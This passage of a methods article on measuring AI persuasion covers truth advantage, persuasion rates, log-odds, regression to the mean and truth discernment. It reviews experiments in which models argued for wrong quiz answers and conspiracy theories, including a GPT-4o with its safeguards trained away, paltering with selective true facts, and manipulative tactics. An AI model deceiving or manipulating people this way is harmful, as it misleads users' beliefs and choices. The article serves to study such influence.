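To test direction, experimenters can assign the same adviser to true positions in some conversations and to false positions in others, at random. Let T be the mean shift toward the adviser when its position is true, and D the mean shift toward it when its position is false. Then:

truth advantage = T − D

A positive truth advantage means people follow the adviser further when it is right than when it is wrong, and a value of zero means it is equally persuasive in both cases.

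In the three-adviser example, the one-sided adviser moves the judge 4.0 points on true claims and 4.8 on false ones, a truth advantage of −0.8. The agreeing adviser moves the judge 30 points whether the judge's leaning is right or wrong, so its truth advantage is zero. The informing adviser never argues for a false position, so D is undefined and so is its truth advantage. An experimenter could instruct it to argue for falsehoods, but then it would no longer be the same adviser. The metric measures how persuasive an adviser is under each instruction, not how often it misleads people when no position is assigned.

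If an adviser argues for the truth in a share q of cases, beliefs move toward the truth by an average of qT − (1 − q)D points, where T is the average shift toward the truth when it argues for the truth and D is the average shift away when it argues against it. People's beliefs therefore become more accurate on average only when q is greater than D / (T + D). For the one-sided adviser, this break-even share is 4.8 / 8.8, so it raises accuracy only when more than about 55% of the claims are true. An adviser with no truth advantage (T = D) has a break-even share of 50%.

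### Paid persuaders and a quiz

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues (also cited as Schoenegger et al.) used this design and included human persuaders for comparison. Of its 1,242 participants, 888 took the quiz and 354 served as persuaders. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts of near-future events. Each quiz taker worked alone, with a human persuader, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Human persuaders earned a bonus for steering quiz takers to the assigned answer.

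| | Compliance with Claude | Compliance with a human | Accuracy with Claude | Accuracy with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser argues for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Adviser argues for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans in both directions. (Accuracy and compliance do not match exactly because nobody knew the answers to the forecasting questions yet. For those, the researchers counted "right" as agreement with a two-week trend when they calculated compliance, and used the real outcome for accuracy.)

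Prior knowledge explains almost all of the gap between Claude's compliance rates, which were 88.6% when it argued for the right answers and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong ones. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, so even if participants had ignored their adviser, about 70% would have "complied" with one arguing for the right answer and 30% with one arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with people working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong ones. The difference of about three points could easily be chance (p = .154), so there is no sign that Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

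The most accurate quiz takers received £10 bonuses, so an adviser who persuaded a participant of a wrong answer reduced that participant's expected earnings.

In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, accuracy rose by 8.3 points with truthful advice and fell by 17.5 points with deceptive advice. DeepSeek was better than the human persuaders at misleading people, but not at helping them. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so this comparison is between two separate experiments.

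Liu and colleagues note that a starting accuracy of 70% leaves more room to fall than to rise. When they dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of people working alone had answered correctly, Claude's effect on accuracy became +15.3 points when it argued for the truth and −10.9 points when it was deceptive. This reversed deception's apparent advantage, so the sign of the difference between the two effects can depend on what people already believe.

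Compliance can also change as people gain experience with an adviser. At the start of the quiz, compliance was about 13 points higher with Claude than with human persuaders, and the gap shrank by about one point with each question. It shrank because people complied less when Claude argued for wrong answers, while compliance with its truthful advice stayed stable. People who had resisted one misleading attempt by Claude became less compliant afterwards, which did not happen with human persuaders. An experiment with only one conversation per person can't detect this learning, so it may underestimate how much more people follow truthful than misleading advice from an adviser they consult repeatedly.

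### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the truth advantage. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated the theory strictly between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued either against the theory (debunking) or for it, which the paper calls "bunking". An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against the theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

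In Study 1, the model was a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed through further training. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. In Study 2, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points and rose by 11.9 points. The standard model's safeguards made little difference, because it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the prompt told it to.

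The means are similar, but the distributions differ. In Study 1, 16% of participants in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those the model encouraged to believe. Arguing for a theory tended to increase many people's belief slightly, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon the theory almost completely. Costello and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models in Study 4, but they had not originally planned the comparison. The scale may also contribute to the difference. Participants in Study 1 started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

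The experiments had no control group that chatted about something else. The researchers relied on previous studies, including *Just the Facts*, in which such groups barely changed. The lack of a control group matters more for a truth advantage than for a single shift. If ratings drifted down by one point without any persuasion, the measured fall would be one point too large and the measured rise one point too small, so the measured truth advantage would be two points too high. Correcting for that drift in Study 2 would change the truth advantage from +1.0 to −1.0. Also, people in the *Just the Facts* control group leaned toward believing their theory, whereas the participants in these experiments were undecided.

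Study 3 used the standard GPT-4o again but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, with a fall of 11.0 points. The rise in belief when the model argued for a theory shrank to 4.6 points. There were two reasons:

- In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. Often it began to present accurate information and ended up arguing the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.
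- When the model did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as in Study 2.

The paper's discussion attributes the change mostly to the model's failure to comply. Based on the paper's figures, however, weaker persuasion in the remaining conversations appears to have contributed at least as much. If every conversation had produced 64% of the earlier effect, the rise would have been about 7.6 points instead of 11.9. That 4.3-point difference is more than half of the total decline.

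A truth advantage can therefore arise because the adviser refuses to argue for falsehoods or argues for them badly, or because judges recognise bad arguments. The metric measures how well people resist falsehoods only when the adviser tries equally hard in both directions. In Studies 1 and 2, the model nearly always tried, and people showed almost no resistance to falsehoods on average. For Study 3, Costello and colleagues also ran the comparison using only conversations in which the model argued for the theory or would have done so if asked. The truth advantage was then about three points (p = .045), roughly half the overall figure.

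Study 4 compared four of the most capable models at the time. The next table shows their results alongside the others. The break-even shares are comparable between the two papers, but the sizes of the shifts are not, because a shift in the quiz is a change in accuracy relative to people working alone, while a shift in the conspiracy experiments is a change in participants' own ratings.

| Adviser | Shift when arguing for the truth | Shift when arguing for a falsehood | Truth advantage | Break-even share of truthful advice |
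|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: paid humans | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 | 50% |
| Quiz: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 15.1 | −2.9 | 55% |
| Quiz: DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 | 17.5 | −9.2 | 68% |
| Conspiracies: GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 | 53% |
| Conspiracies: standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 | 48% |
| Conspiracies: GPT-4o told to be truthful | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 | 29% |
| Conspiracies: Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 | 58% |
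| Conspiracies: Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | +9.2 | 39% |
| Conspiracies: Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 | 53% |

The break-even shares rest on the assumption that people respond the same way however often the adviser misleads them, and the quiz results give some reason to doubt this. The values for individual models in Study 4 are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the 95% confidence intervals of the two shifts overlap.

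The fourth model, GPT-5.2, differed from the others. It argued for the conspiracy in only 21.4% of the conversations where the prompt asked it to, and argued against it in most of the rest. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 14.0 points in the group it was supposed to convince. That is a very large truth advantage, but it reflects the model's behaviour and is weak evidence of how well users can spot a falsehood.

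Lying more did not reliably make a model more persuasive. When arguing for a conspiracy, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 88.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 40.7% of the time, yet Claude raised belief further. Even in Study 1, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 points. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Checking claims one by one would not catch this practice, which is known as paltering.

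After the final rating, every participant in the groups that heard arguments for a conspiracy received a corrective debrief. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. Then they talked to a new GPT-4o model, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. In Study 4, the debunking groups also received the debrief, and their reduced belief persisted, so the procedure might serve as a test of manipulation. Participants received the disclosure and the rebuttal together and rated their belief again immediately afterwards, so the experiments do not show which part worked or how long the correction lasts.

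Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and stated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post something in favour of the conspiracy fell by 23.9 percentage points. After the opposite treatment, it rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. People whose private belief had shifted far toward the conspiracy were apparently reluctant to promote it in public. These were mock posts and stated intentions, but they suggest that belief shifts of the same size can have different consequences.

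### Flips, commitments and card readers

When a question has no ground truth, researchers can't measure compliance with a right answer or a truth advantage. Akbulut and colleagues used tasks about public policy, finance and health, so they could measure only belief shifts and behaviour.

They reported flips and strengthening separately. A participant who started on the opposite side from the model could count only as a flip, and one who started on its side, or at exactly 50, could count only as strengthening. Separating the two is useful because a flip changes what someone will choose, whereas strengthening, which is how the agreeing adviser works, may leave the choice unchanged but make the person harder to persuade later.

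Two further measures recorded what participants would do. In the policy task, they were the petition and the donation. In the finance task, participants could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen strategy, and in the health task they could consult an adviser and pay for a trial of the supplement. The organisations and products were fictitious, but participants did not know that at the time. Because money was involved, these commitments are harder to dismiss as politeness toward the experimenter than a changed rating.

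All four measures were odds ratios relative to participants who read one-sided cards, so they depend on how persuasive the cards are as well as on what the adviser does. In the three-adviser example, the one-sided adviser flips 22 of 50 opposing ratings, so the odds are 22 / 28, or about 0.79. If weak cards flip 10 of 50, their odds are 0.25 and the adviser's odds ratio is 3.1. If better-written cards flip 20 of 50, their odds are 0.67 and the same adviser's ratio is 1.2.

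An odds ratio of 1 in this experiment means that the conversation was as effective as the cards. A ratio below 1 means that it was less effective, though it may still have moved people toward the model's position. On health questions, for example, the model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened existing views less often than the cards did, but many of its users may still have moved in its direction. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they resembled focus group reviews, while the finance cards resembled analysts' opinions and the policy cards resembled search results.

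The measured effects were largest in finance and smallest in health, but the cards may partly explain this ranking. Estimating the model's total influence would have required another group that saw no arguments.

Comparing the two AI groups with each other avoids the problem, since both faced the same questions and the comparison doesn't involve the cards. The model was instructed to use manipulative tactics in only one group, so the comparison also bears on the premise about reasoning, which belief shift alone cannot settle. On policy questions, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue with that instruction and 8.8% without it. Participants in both groups flipped and strengthened more often than the card readers, and signed more petitions, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures. In other domains, the explicit instruction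 did have some effect, leading to more strengthening in finance and more flips in health.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end in the change the model was promoting. Conversations in which the model disparaged other groups, or made participants doubt their surroundings, were more likely to. These correlations were not corrected for the number of tests, and the causation could run backwards, since a model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting. The comparison between the two randomly assigned sets of instructions is better evidence, and it suggests that a count of manipulative cues poorly predicts how many people will change their minds.

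Belief shift also does not reliably predict action. In the health and policy tasks, participants in India strengthened their views less often than those in the UK and the US but were more willing to make commitments, including with their own money. An evaluator who looked only at ratings would have concluded that the model had less influence on the participants in India.

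## How prior beliefs distort measured persuasion

A judge's prior determines how far their belief can move and how large a given change looks on each scale. Two studies of the same adviser can therefore report very different effects just because their participants started with different priors.

### Ceilings and log-odds

A ceiling effect limits how far an adviser can raise a belief that is already strong. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points, while one who starts at 30 can rise by 70. If half the judges start at each of these values, an adviser who brings everyone to 100 gets a mean belief shift of only 37.5 points. A floor effect similarly limits how far an adviser can lower a belief that is already weak.

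Percentage points also count a change the same wherever it falls on the scale, while log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p), give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. A judge who goes from 50% to 60% gains 10 points and 0.41 in log-odds, but one who goes from 90% to 95% gains only 5 points and 0.75 in log-odds.

The case for log-odds comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1.5 whatever the prior, which adds 0.41 to the log-odds. A judge at 50% should move to 60%, and a judge at 90% should move to only 93%. If the change is measured in percentage points, the second judge looks more stubborn, although both responded correctly to the same evidence.

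In the three-adviser example, the two scales give these results:

| | Mean shift toward the adviser, in points | Mean shift toward the adviser, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Informing adviser | +16 | +0.75 |
| One-sided adviser | +4.4 | +0.18 |
| Agreeing adviser | +30 | +1.79 |

On average, the agreeing adviser shifts beliefs 1.9 times as much as the informing adviser when the shift is measured in points, and 2.4 times as much in log-odds. The ratio is larger in log-odds because the agreeing adviser pushes every rating to 0.9 or 0.1, where each point changes the log-odds more. Using log-odds corrects for the ceiling, but it doesn't make belief shift a better way to distinguish an informative adviser from a flattering one.

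### The persuasion rate

Economists who study the news media have their own way of allowing for different starting points. The persuasion rate is the share of people a message convinces, among those who would not have taken the position without it:

persuasion rate = (treated − control) / (1 − control)

One measure of persuasion starts with the share of people who hold a position after receiving a message and subtracts the share in a comparable group that did not receive it. It then divides the difference by the share of the comparison group that does not hold the position. If the message raises the share from 20% to 30%, the result is 10 / 80, or 12.5%. A rise from 80% to 90% is also 10 points, but the result is 10 / 20, or 50%.

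*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) traces the formula to a 2007 paper by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan on how the conservative Fox News Channel affected voting as it entered local cable markets. DellaVigna and Kaplan applied the formula to other studies in a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*. In one set of laboratory experiments, for example, a 30-second political advertisement raised support for the party behind it from 53.0% to 56.8%. Support could have risen by at most 47 points, so the 3.8-point increase is a persuasion rate of 8%.

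The full formula also divides by the difference in exposure between the two groups, because many people who can get a channel never watch it. The result depends heavily on that difference. According to the abstract of the 2007 paper, quoted on political scientist Nyhan's website, Fox News convinced 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how its audience was measured. Chatbot experiments mostly avoid this problem because the researchers know who had the conversation.

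Jun and Lee worked out when the simple formula gives the true share of people persuaded. It requires three assumptions:

1. The message pushes nobody away from the position.
2. Who receives the message is effectively random.
3. Everyone in the treated group receives the message, and nobody in the control group does.

Without random assignment, a measured persuasion rate can reflect beliefs people already held. In a 2003 survey that DellaVigna and Kaplan discuss, 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that the US had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, compared with 22% of the whole sample. These figures give a persuasion rate of 14%, but people who already held the belief may have preferred Fox News.

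When only some people are exposed, the estimate can even exceed 100%. Suppose 10% of a town starts watching a new channel, and support for a party rises from 60% to 65% as a result. The channel has convinced half of its new viewers, but dividing 0.05 by 0.10 × 0.40 gives 125%. The calculation uses the unpersuaded share of the whole town, 40%, although the new viewers may all have started out unpersuaded.

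In experiments on AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the message drives nobody away. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) divides people into the already persuaded, the never persuadable, the persuadable and the contrarians, whom the message repels. If a message wins over 14% of a population and repels 4%, support might rise from 20% to 30%. The formula divides that 10-point gain by the 80% who did not already agree, which gives 12.5%, but the message convinced 14 of those 80 percentage points, or 17.5%. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) notes that the formula gives only a lower bound when a message repels some people.

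In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 participants rated claims before and after reading an AI response. A surprisingly large number of ratings moved away from the AI's stance, often because the participant had misread it. Some of these movements may also be noise.

A reverse version of the rate, which *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) applies to televised election debates, starts from the people who hold the position after the message. It is the share of them who would not have held it otherwise. The two rates rank the same 10-point gains in opposite orders:

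| Share holding the position | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Persuasion rate | Reverse persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 30% | 10 | 0.54 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 50% → 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 20% | 17% |
| 80% → 90% | 10 | 0.81 | 50% | 11% |

A campaigner needs the persuasion rate to estimate what share of holdouts a message will convert. The reverse rate is better for estimating what share of a movement's supporters believe because of the message.

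In the three-adviser example, no answer moves against the adviser, so the persuasion rates equal the flip rates (50% for the informing adviser and 44% for the one-sided adviser). The agreeing adviser again has no rate because the denominator is zero.

Whether an experiment appears to show a truth advantage can also depend on the scale. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's deceptive advice lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, while its truthful advice raised it by only 12.2. But people working alone were right 70.2% of the time, so truthful advice could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points. Its 12.2-point gain is therefore a persuasion rate of 41%, compared with 22% for deceptive advice, which could have lowered accuracy by up to 70.2 points. In log-odds the two effects are almost equal, at 0.69 for truthful advice and 0.65 for deceptive advice. A truth advantage that appears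 on only one of these scales is weak evidence that people can detect falsehoods.

### Regression to the mean

*Just the Facts* needed a control group partly because people recruited for their high first ratings tend to give lower ratings the second time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. This is regression to the mean. Someone who rates a claim at 90 may have felt unusually sure that day or dragged the slider a little too far.

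In the simplest model, where m is the average rating and r is the correlation between two ratings of the same claim without any influence in between:

expected second rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

If the population mean is 50 and the test-retest correlation is 0.8, a group that starts at 90 will average 82 the second time, even without any persuasion. A study without a control group will therefore overstate the effect of an adviser who argues against the claim by 8 points, and understate the effect of one who argues for it by the same amount.

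A group that starts at 55 drifts by only one point under the same assumptions. Recruiting uncertain people, as Costello and colleagues did for their experiments on conspiracy theories, therefore reduces the drift and leaves room for ratings to move in both directions. It works less well when most of the population rejects the claim. If the average rating in the population is 20, a group that starts at 55 would drift down to 48. The larger drawback is that uncertain people may respond to true and false arguments differently from confident people.

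### Four experiments with helpful and unhelpful advisers

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this difference in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, although their main question was whether people learn which advisers to trust. Judges first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly puzzles in physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates.

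Each judge then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, who argued for an assigned answer. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed adviser twice and an unhelpful adviser never. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the judge's first answer. The adviser was therefore right for about half of the judges in Experiments 1, 2 and 4, but always wrong in Experiment 3, because there the researchers chose the question each judge had answered correctly with the most confidence.

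Experiments 1, 2 and 3 had 123, 128 and 420 students. Experiment 4 recruited adults online, 263 of whom served as judges. The table shows how often judges adopted the adviser's answer in the final conversation. In the feedback conditions, judges learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Judges' confidence beforehand | After a helpful record | After a mixed record | After an unhelpful record |
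|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

The adviser's record affected judges only when they received feedback. In Experiment 2, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Judges noticed some of the difference, rating the helpful adviser as wrong less often, but they relied on the others just as much. In Experiment 1, judges recognised that the unhelpful adviser was unreliable but could not tell why, rating honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

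Judges mostly started out trusting the AI and lost trust when they saw evidence of errors. In Experiment 4, when the helpful AI disagreed with the judge, it won 83% of first conversations and 90% of final ones, but the increase was not statistically significant. An exploratory comparison that better matched conversations on how often the AI was right found a rise from 74% to 90%. Human advisers gained almost nothing from a good record, perhaps because their explanations were poor even when their answers were right.

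### How often judges would have switched anyway

Across the three groups in Experiment 1, the adviser won 79% of the final conversations. These were the questions the judges had been least sure about, and some of them might have changed their answer without any advice. Jones and colleagues therefore compared the success rate with a chance baseline. For a judge with confidence c, written as a number from 0 to 1, it is:

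chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

The baseline is the rate at which judges would switch by chance, which ranges from 0% for a judge who is certain to 50% for one who has no idea. It averaged 40% on the final questions in Experiment 1, and the adviser's success rate was 39 points higher. In Experiment 3, judges were so confident that the baseline was only about 2.8%. The AI won 42% of the final conversations, roughly half the raw success rate in Experiment 1 but also about 39 points above chance. Using the baseline as the control group in the persuasion rate formula gives 65% for Experiment 1 and 40% for Experiment 3.

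The baseline assumes that an unsure judge makes a new guess each time, but people may stick to a guess to stay consistent. In the three-adviser example, a rating of 0.6 or 0.4 corresponds to a confidence of 0.2, which gives a baseline of 40%. The one-sided adviser flips 44% of opposing answers, so it would seem barely better than chance, even though the judge in the example would never have switched without it.

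The formula also assumes that 0% on the slider means a pure guess. A judge who used 50% for a guess would get a baseline of 25% instead of the correct 50%. None of the four experiments included a group that answered the questions twice without advice, which would have measured switching directly. The closest substitute is the group in Experiment 3 that received feedback and hints from an unhelpful source. Only 6% of those judges switched, which suggests that people rarely abandon a confident answer on their own.

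On the final questions in Experiment 1, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Regression to the mean probably contributed to the rise in confidence, because the researchers had picked each judge's least confident answers. But it can't explain the whole rise, because it would not push confidence above the judges' average across all 30 questions, which was about 65%.

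The study's design explains why the judges' accuracy barely changed. The adviser was right for about half of the judges, and it won 76% of the time when right and 82% when wrong, so corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out.

Constant disagreement also helps explain why these effects exceed the 5 to 15 points typical elsewhere. The researchers measured the change in confidence on a scale where someone 90% sure of the adviser's answer can move only 5 points toward it, while someone 90% sure of the other answer can move 95. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, judges moved 53 points toward an AI that disagreed with them and 8 points away from one that agreed.

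### Why confident judges showed a truth advantage

In Experiments 1 and 2, the final conversations showed no truth advantage. To find out why, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the judge and its track record did not give away whether it was right. The AI won 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The gap depended strongly on how confident the judges had been, as the fitted success rates show:

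| Judge's initial confidence | AI right, judge wrong | AI wrong, judge right | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confidence made judges who were right much harder to persuade, but it made little difference to judges who were wrong. A plausible reason is that people who are confidently right often know something that exposes a false argument, while people who are confidently wrong have no such knowledge to counter a true one. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because judges who are equally confident in an answer have equal room to move away from it, whether it is right or wrong.

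The conversation also seems to have mattered. In the early rounds of Experiment 3 without feedback, the AI won 81% of its disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. One-line hints, which gave an answer but no reasons, succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false, so the true answers were not simply more plausible to begin with. This comparison is less clean than the pooled one because the adviser that told the truth also had the better record.

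Part of the advantage came from the advisers' difficulty defending falsehoods. Across the four experiments, the AI conceded in 8% of conversations where it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where it had to defend a true one. Excluding concessions reduced the pooled advantage from 10 points to 8, which was no longer quite significant (p = .053), but strengthened the link with confidence. Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a falsehood against their own first answer, winning 26% of those final conversations.

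These results suggest that a study of uncertain people could miss a truth advantage. If a rating of 50 means complete uncertainty, all the undecided participants in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues had less than 50% confidence on the scale that Jones and colleagues used. At 50% confidence, the fitted truth advantage was only about one point. The finding that GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them may therefore not hold for people with firm views. Science puzzles and conspiracy theories differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't correct the conspiracy results, but it is a reason to repeat the experiments with confident participants.

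The judges were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so the pattern also doesn't mean that confidence protects people in general.

### Correcting for the prior

Random assignment gives the treated and control groups the same mix of priors on average. Regression to the mean then affects both groups equally and cancels out in the comparison, as long as people don't drop out of one group more than the other. Random assignment does not remove ceiling effects, and the estimated effect applies to the mix of priors in that sample. Random assignment can also fail in practice. In Experiment 4, 66 of the 141 people in the AI group were there because the software had found no human partner for them within three minutes. The AI's lead over human advisers remained when these people were excluded.

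Researchers can also adjust for the prior with a regression such as:

final rating = a + b × first rating + effect × treated

The variable "treated" is 1 for people who met the adviser and 0 for the control group. Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise and corrects for groups whose first ratings happen to differ, like those in the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues. The adjustment assumes that the relationship between first and final ratings is linear, with the same slope in both groups, but a ceiling on the rating scale makes the relationship curve. It also estimates a single effect for everyone, so if an adviser moves uncertain people by 20 points and confident people by 4, the estimate will fall between the two, depending on who signed up. Without random assignment, adjusting for a noisy first rating cannot fully account for differences in what people believed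 beforehand.

Stratifying by the prior means estimating the effect separately for people whose first ratings fell in different ranges, or letting the effect vary with the first rating. Jones and colleagues found the truth advantage among confident judges this way, but their confidence analysis was exploratory and needs replication. Each range needs enough participants, and researchers should choose the cut-offs before they see the results. Noise in the first rating puts some people in the wrong range, which tends to hide differences between ranges.

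Log-odds make shifts from different starting points comparable only if the ratings behave like probabilities, and many ratings don't. Wu and colleagues used the same slider from 0% to 100% to record how likely participants thought a factual claim was to be true and how far they agreed with an opinion. Someone who agrees 90% with a policy isn't giving odds of nine to one on anything, so converting that rating to log-odds produces a number with no clear meaning.

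Even for factual claims, converting ratings to log-odds exaggerates small movements near the ends of the scale. A rating of 100 has infinite log-odds, so researchers must replace it with a lower number. If they use 99, a participant who moves from 98 to 100 gains 0.70 in log-odds. If they use 99.9, the gain is 3.0, more than seven times the gain from 50 to 60. People often round their answers, so a few who round 98 up to 100 could dominate the average.

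For opinions, a shift in points within each range of starting beliefs is easier to defend. For factual claims, researchers can report both points and log-odds and check whether the conclusion depends on the choice. Jones and colleagues made a similar check by measuring both the share of judges who switched and the change in judges' confidence. The truth advantage grew with initial confidence on both measures.

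## Truth discernment: telling true claims from false ones

Truth discernment measures how well a judge's ratings separate true claims from false ones, whereas belief shift ignores which claims are true. Misinformation researchers have long used truth discernment but disagree about how to calculate it. The disagreement matters for experiments on AI influence because the most common formula gives credit to the agreeing adviser.

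### The rating gap

The common score is a simple difference:

rating gap = mean rating of true claims − mean rating of false claims

In the three-adviser example, the judge's initial ratings average 52 out of 100 for the true claims and 48 for the false ones, a gap of 4 points. The informing adviser widens the gap to 36 points, and the one-sided adviser narrows it to 3.2.

*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends discernment as the main outcome for testing measures against misinformation, and notes that researchers typically calculate it as the gap between ratings of true and false claims. Many earlier studies had asked people to rate only false claims. In such a study, someone who distrusts all news looks well protected, and a treatment that lowers belief in everything by 10 points looks like a success, even though it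 leaves the rating gap unchanged. When Guay and colleagues reanalysed seven studies, they found treatments that lowered belief in false content but left discernment unchanged, because belief in true content had fallen just as much.

They also recommended looking at true and false claims separately afterwards, since the gap can change by the same amount whether people come to believe more of everything or less of everything. A chatbot widens the gap by 10 points if it raises belief in true claims by 15 points and in false ones by 5, but also if it lowers belief in true claims by 5 points and in false ones by 15.

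The simple difference gives true and false claims equal weight, and Guay and colleagues ask researchers to justify that choice in advance. True news is far more common than false news, so a general rise in doubt can do more harm than the difference shows. Suppose an adviser lowers belief in false claims by 10 points and in true claims by 5. The difference grows by 5 points. But if 90% of the claims a person sees are true, their ratings move an average of 3.5 points further from the truth (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10).

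The agreeing adviser exposes a different weakness. It changes none of the judge's answers, yet the gap grows from 4 points to 16.

### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception and memory, separates two things that the rating gap mixes together: how well a judge can tell true claims from false ones, and how readily the judge answers "true". It assumes that each claim gives the judge some amount of evidence that the claim is true. True claims usually give more evidence than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge answers "true" when the evidence passes a cut-off, called the criterion.

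Discrimination, measured by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell the groups apart. The measure c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The judge needs little evidence to answer "true" when c is negative and a lot when it is positive.

Both can be calculated from the hit rate H and the false-positive rate F:

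d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Before any advice, H is 0.6 and F is 0.4, so d′ is 0.253 + 0.253 = 0.51 and c is 0. The one-sided adviser raises H to 0.8 and F to 0.64. This leaves d′ almost unchanged at 0.84 − 0.36 = 0.48 but moves c to −0.60.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, warn that c can change even if the judge's cut-off does not, so a lower c does not necessarily mean that the judge has become less demanding. For example, an adviser who gives a convincing argument for every claim adds evidence to true and false claims alike. More of both then pass the fixed cut-off, and c falls just as it would if the adviser had nagged the judge into accepting weaker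 evidence. A change in c therefore indicates one-sided influence but not how it worked.

### The ROC curve

H and F describe a single cut-off, usually the middle of the scale, but ratings let researchers use several. On a scale from 1 to 7, they can count only ratings of 7 as "true", then ratings of 6 or 7, and so on, calculating H and F each time. Plotting each H against its F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A judge who cannot tell true claims from false ones produces a diagonal line, and a better judge produces a curve that bows further above it.

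The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the example, the judge initially rates the true claim higher in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of such pairs and rates the two equally in 48%, so the AUC is 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60.

| | Mean rating, true claims | Mean rating, false claims | Rating gap | d′ | c | AUC |
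|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 52 | 48 | 4 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.60 |
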